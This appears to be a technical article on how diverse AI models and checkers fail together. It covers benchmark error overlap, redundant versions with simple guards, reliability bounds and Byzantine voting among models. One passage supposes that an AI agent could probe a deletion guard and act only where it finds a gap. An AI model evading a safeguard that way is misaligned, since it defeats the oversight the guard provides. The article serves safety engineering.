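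A wrong answer key marks good models wrong more often than bad ones, because good models more often give the correct answer. Suppose that 2% of the keys are wrong and that models otherwise fail independently. For two models that know the answer to 60% of the questions, the matching rate rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. For two that know 90%, it rises to 0.68.

The result depends on the measure, even within the same data. Kim and colleagues also divided the number of matching wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong. By this measure, one model's accuracy made no difference on the Hugging Face questions if its partner had average accuracy, although pairs of accurate models still matched more. On Helm, the effect of one model's accuracy fell by more than half.

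Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for AI-written code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Their score counts tests that two programs both fail, whether or not the wrong outputs match. It also tends to be low when one program fails far fewer tests than the other. Suppose a good program fails two of a problem's 30 tests, and a poor one fails the same two and 13 others. The pair scores only 1.4, even though the poor program fails every test that the good one fails. Two poor programs that fail the same 15 tests score 5.4. Part of the lower overlap for strong models may therefore come from how the score is calculated.

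The tasks differ too. In the programming study, stronger models avoided errors that many weaker models shared, such as running out of time on large inputs. On multiple-choice tests, learning more facts may mainly remove errors that few models share, while the questions that mislead many models remain a problem.

The studies' different baselines add to the contrast. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs within one problem at a time, so a problem that was hard for every model could not raise the score by itself. Kim and colleagues pooled thousands of questions, so a few misleading ones could raise the matching rate for every pair of strong models.

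*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found another exception besides code. It scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from what was wanted. The weaker models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. The lower figure comes from a single pair of strong models, and with only 62 tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.35.

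The leaderboard results are good evidence that when two strong models both miss a multiple-choice question, they often give the same wrong answer, but they do not show that strong models fail together more often than weak ones. For a voter or comparator, a pair that rarely fails is usually better than a pair that often fails in different ways, though the remaining errors of the more reliable pair will be harder to catch.

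### What data on released models leave out

Nobody assigned architectures to these models at random, and companies often keep training details private. A regression can adjust for size and accuracy, but it cannot hold the training data constant as the comparison of Pythia and Mamba does.

Selection narrows the range of models further. Kim and colleagues began with the 500 most accurate models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. This might have excluded a somewhat less accurate model with an unusual architecture that failed on different questions, and so could have been a useful partner for a transformer. Developers also tend to release models that do well on the same benchmarks, which favours models that get the same questions right.

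Chen's pool included some hybrids, such as Jamba Large 1.7 and Granite 4.0 H Micro, but the published β is not enough to tell whether they lowered it. Any problem that only a hybrid solved is already excluded from the 17, and Chen does not report β for the pool without the hybrids. The hybrids also still use attention, so they would be a limited test of replacing it.

The average effect of a label among existing models therefore poorly predicts what a deliberately different model would do. Such a model could share most of its errors with transformers and still lower β by solving a few problems that all of them miss. It could also have a low correlation with every other model and leave β unchanged.

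## Designing and measuring diversity that reduces joint failure

Two versions can fail together because of anything they share, such as a training text, a camera or a sentence in the specification. Each method of forcing diversity removes only some of these shared causes. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they separate the versions, from least to most.

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
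|---|---|---|
| Random start or prompt | Accidents of one training run or one wording | Architecture, training data, input, specification |
| Architecture | Limits on how a network handles its input, such as losing track of a changing state | Training data, input, specification |
| Training data and objective | Gaps, false claims and wrong labels in one dataset; habits that one kind of training rewards | Input, specification |
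| Sensors or information | Missing or misleading input | Specification |
| Kind of checker (a rule, test or proof) | Mistakes typical of trained models | Specification, and any input the checker also reads |

The first three rows follow the ranking that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found for image recognition. The order of the last two is based on reasoning about causes, not on an experiment that compared all five.

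A new random start here means a new training run, not a second answer from a finished model. New training data can be hard to find for language models because most developers draw on much of the same public text.

Different sensors can help where no amount of training would. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention nuclear protection systems whose channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. But the second sensor has to detect what the first one misses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart with a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The LiDAR was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but in the laboratory it failed to detect an obstacle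 there or misjudged its distance. This problem had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation.

Nothing in the table corrects a mistaken specification. Bishop describes an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection program for a nuclear reactor. When the researchers compared the programs' outputs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults affected only one version, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two affected two versions. Separate specifications might help, but Bishop warns that they may not be equivalent, in which case correct versions will disagree. Bishop suggests that adding a second protective system that works differently may make more sense. For an AI system, the specification includes the prompt, the instructions for labelling data and whatever the training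 rewards. Two models that learn to approve every loan likely to be repaid will both ignore whether the loan is good for the borrower, however differently they work inside.

A checker that is not a trained model avoids most of the other shared causes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating AI components as untrusted black boxes and checking them while the system runs, with conventional software where possible. Conventional software suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a model draws up a school timetable, a short program can confirm that no teacher is booked in two rooms at once. But conventional software can't reliably recognise a pedestrian in a picture, so the checker for that task may have to be another model. Bloomfield and Rushby want such a checker to be different from the first model and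 demonstrably more reliable. A less reliable one can also catch errors if it fails on different inputs from the first model, but it will raise more false alarms.

### Pairing a complex version with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much a simple second version can add to a system's reliability. They based their analysis on the Sizewell B reactor, which either of two systems can shut down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that its design might plausibly have none.

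They call a version perfect if it never causes the critical failure, however long it runs. At Sizewell, that failure is not shutting the reactor down when necessary. Let p_A be the probability that the complex version, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple version, B, is not perfect. The pair fails only when both versions fail, and a perfect B never fails. Therefore

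P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Multiplying two versions' failure rates can underestimate how often they fail together, because both may fail on the same hard inputs. Multiplying A's failure rate, p_A, by the probability that B contains a fault, p_B, avoids this problem. Whether B contains a fault does not vary from one input to the next, so A's failure on a particular input is not evidence about it. The formula also treats a faulty B as failing on every input where A fails, so hard inputs cannot push the true joint failure rate above p_A × p_B.

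Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in 100,000. This bound averages over the uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99% chance that the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that it fails on up to one demand in 1,000.

In practice, p_A and p_B are estimates, and the doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some such common cause exists, and assume that the pair always fails if it does:

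P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest a value for C of one in 100,000, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use. This doubles the bound in the example to about two in 100,000. Improving the two versions further then lowers the bound very little. If p_A and p_B were each one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over one in 100,000.

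Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* gives a rule that multiplies the claimed failure probabilities of two versions and adds the doubts about those claims. The rule works even if the doubts are linked. For example, someone who is 95% sure that version A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure of the same for version B, can be 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

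The argument applies only if either version can put the system into a safe state without the other. Testers must measure p_A on demands like those in real use. B must be simple enough that a claim of perfection is credible, ideally with a mathematical proof that it works. Littlewood and Rushby consider a p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for such a version. If B fails once in its final tests, p_B becomes 1 and the bound is no better than A's failure rate.

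This rules out a second language model as B, whatever its architecture. Any such model will make some mistakes, so p_B is effectively 1, and the joint failure rate again depends on how much the two models' hard inputs overlap. B would have to be something like a small guard program that stops an AI agent from deleting files outside its own folder. If the agent attempts such a deletion in one task in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the guard has a gap, the numbers are the same as in the reactor example. But unlike reactor software, an agent could probe the guard and delete files only when it finds a gap. It would then fail more often when the guard is imperfect, so multiplying the two probabilities would no longer be valid.

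A monitor can also work perfectly and check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The plane was stalling and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

### Byzantine voting among AI models

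deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that several AI models should have to agree before a system takes an important action. Byzantine fault tolerance comes from distributed computing. It keeps a group of computers in agreement even if some of them fail or send contradictory messages. To tolerate f faulty members, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members, and 2f + 1 of them must approve a decision. For one faulty model, this means three approvals out of four. Any two sets of three have at least two models in common, and at least one of those two is not faulty. A faulty model therefore cannot get two conflicting decisions approved by sending different messages to different models.

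However, the protocol does not make the models' mistakes independent. If one flaw affects more than f models, the guarantee no longer holds, as deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge. Suppose each of four models is wrong on 1% of inputs. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong on about 0.06% of inputs. If half of each model's errors fall on inputs that all four get wrong, the figure is at least 0.5%. The protocol approves a wrong answer if three of the four models give it.

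deVadoss and Artzt recommend N-version diversity as the remedy, with different architectures, training data, hardware and suppliers. They point to the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth running a separately written program. But they report no measurements of how often diverse AI models fail together, and they call guaranteed divergence in failure modes an open research question.

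deVadoss and Artzt describe a car in which four of five decision modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on, which is right only if the four are correct. Braking whenever any module detects a person would be safer in this case but would cause more false alarms, a trade-off they also discuss.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. But they did not measure the correlation between the golf cart's two ways of judging distance, and they say that assessing the arrangement would require analysing that correlation in detail.

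Retraining one part of a system can introduce new errors even when it improves accuracy. In one experiment, retraining a neural network that classifies internet traffic as clean or as an attack on more data raised its accuracy on 170,603 test cases from 97.7% to 99%, but the network now got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. At 99% accuracy there are about 1,700 errors in total, so nearly half of them were new. If a second version also got any of those 784 cases wrong, retraining would have created new joint failures while improving the network's accuracy. Developers therefore need to measure joint failures again after every update.

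### Predicting shared errors from ordinary replies

Measuring joint failures requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from open-ended replies, which need no answer key. They gave 38 models 100 prompts, collected 50 replies to each prompt from every model, and measured how well replies from different models compressed together. Compression software shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two replies with patterns in common take up less space together than separately. If L(x) is the compressed length of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined end to end, the distance between them is

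[L(xy) − min(L(x), L(y))] / max(L(x), L(y)).

The compression distance between two replies is close to 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have no patterns in common. Replies can compress similarly just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled each reply, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances did not predict.

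They then compared these distances with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, after correcting for chance. More distant pairs shared fewer errors. The partial rank correlation between distance and shared errors, controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning, was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The average excess of matching errors was 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant.

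The fall of nearly half is an average over many pairs, so it is a weak guide for a developer choosing one pair. The square of −0.216 is about 0.05, so distance explains only about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls. If the measurements are roughly normally distributed, and two pairs of models are similar in accuracy and in the meaning of their replies, the more distant pair will have fewer excess shared errors about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. When Tieman and Markou controlled only for accuracy, the correlation was −0.148, which lowers the figure to about 55%.

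The result also depends on the correction for character frequencies. Without it, more distant pairs shared slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a vote more accurate. Their measure might help narrow a long list of candidates when no answer key exists, but it required 5,000 replies from each model. A developer who has questions with known answers from the real task would learn more by testing the candidates on those.

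### Testing whether a second architecture is worth having

A good test has to answer two questions: whether a different architecture makes models fail on different inputs, and whether the second model is worth its cost. The first requires a matched comparison of transformers and recurrent models, which is affordable only at small sizes:

1. Train four of each kind on the same text by the same method, from different random starts.
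2. Adjust their sizes until all eight are about equally accurate on a separate set of questions. Otherwise a model that is simply better will look like a more diverse partner.
3. Define failure and check the answer key before looking at any results.
4. Choose 2,000 hard questions that between a quarter and three quarters of a wide panel of other models get wrong. Using the eight test models to choose the questions would bias the result, because it would favour questions on which they fail together.
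5. For every pair, count the questions that both models get wrong.

Suppose each model gets half of the questions wrong, and the counts are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Both wrong, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Expected if failures are independent | 500 |
| Expected from the difficulty of each question | 540 |
| One transformer and one recurrent model | 620 |
| Two models of the same kind | 700 |

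The second row is the per-question baseline, calculated by squaring the share of the panel that failed each question and adding up the results. The 40 extra joint failures come from questions that are hard for models in general. The next 80 probably come from the training text and method that all eight models share. Changing the architecture removed the last 80.

In a real experiment, transformer pairs and recurrent pairs would have different totals. Researchers should compare the mixed pairs with the better of these two types, because Littlewood and Miller's formula guarantees that, apart from chance, mixed pairs will do at least as well as the average of the two. With only eight models, chance could matter a good deal, and Tieman and Markou's method of resampling whole models would show how much.

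Whether to buy a second model or spend the same money on one better model is a separate question. Developers should test it with models that are for sale and with inputs in the proportions expected in use. Hatton and Sha disagreed about the equivalent choice for ordinary software.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 300 of 10,000 inputs. Both are wrong on 120 of the same inputs, and on 100 of those they give the same wrong answer. A comparator lets those 100 errors through and sends 380 disagreements to a person. A single model that costs as much as the pair is wrong on 150 inputs. The pair lets fewer errors through, but people handle 380 of its cases, so for a fair comparison the single model should also pass on the 380 answers it is least sure of. If those include 60 of its errors, it lets 90 through and is better than the pair. If they include only 40, it lets 110 through and the pair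 is better.
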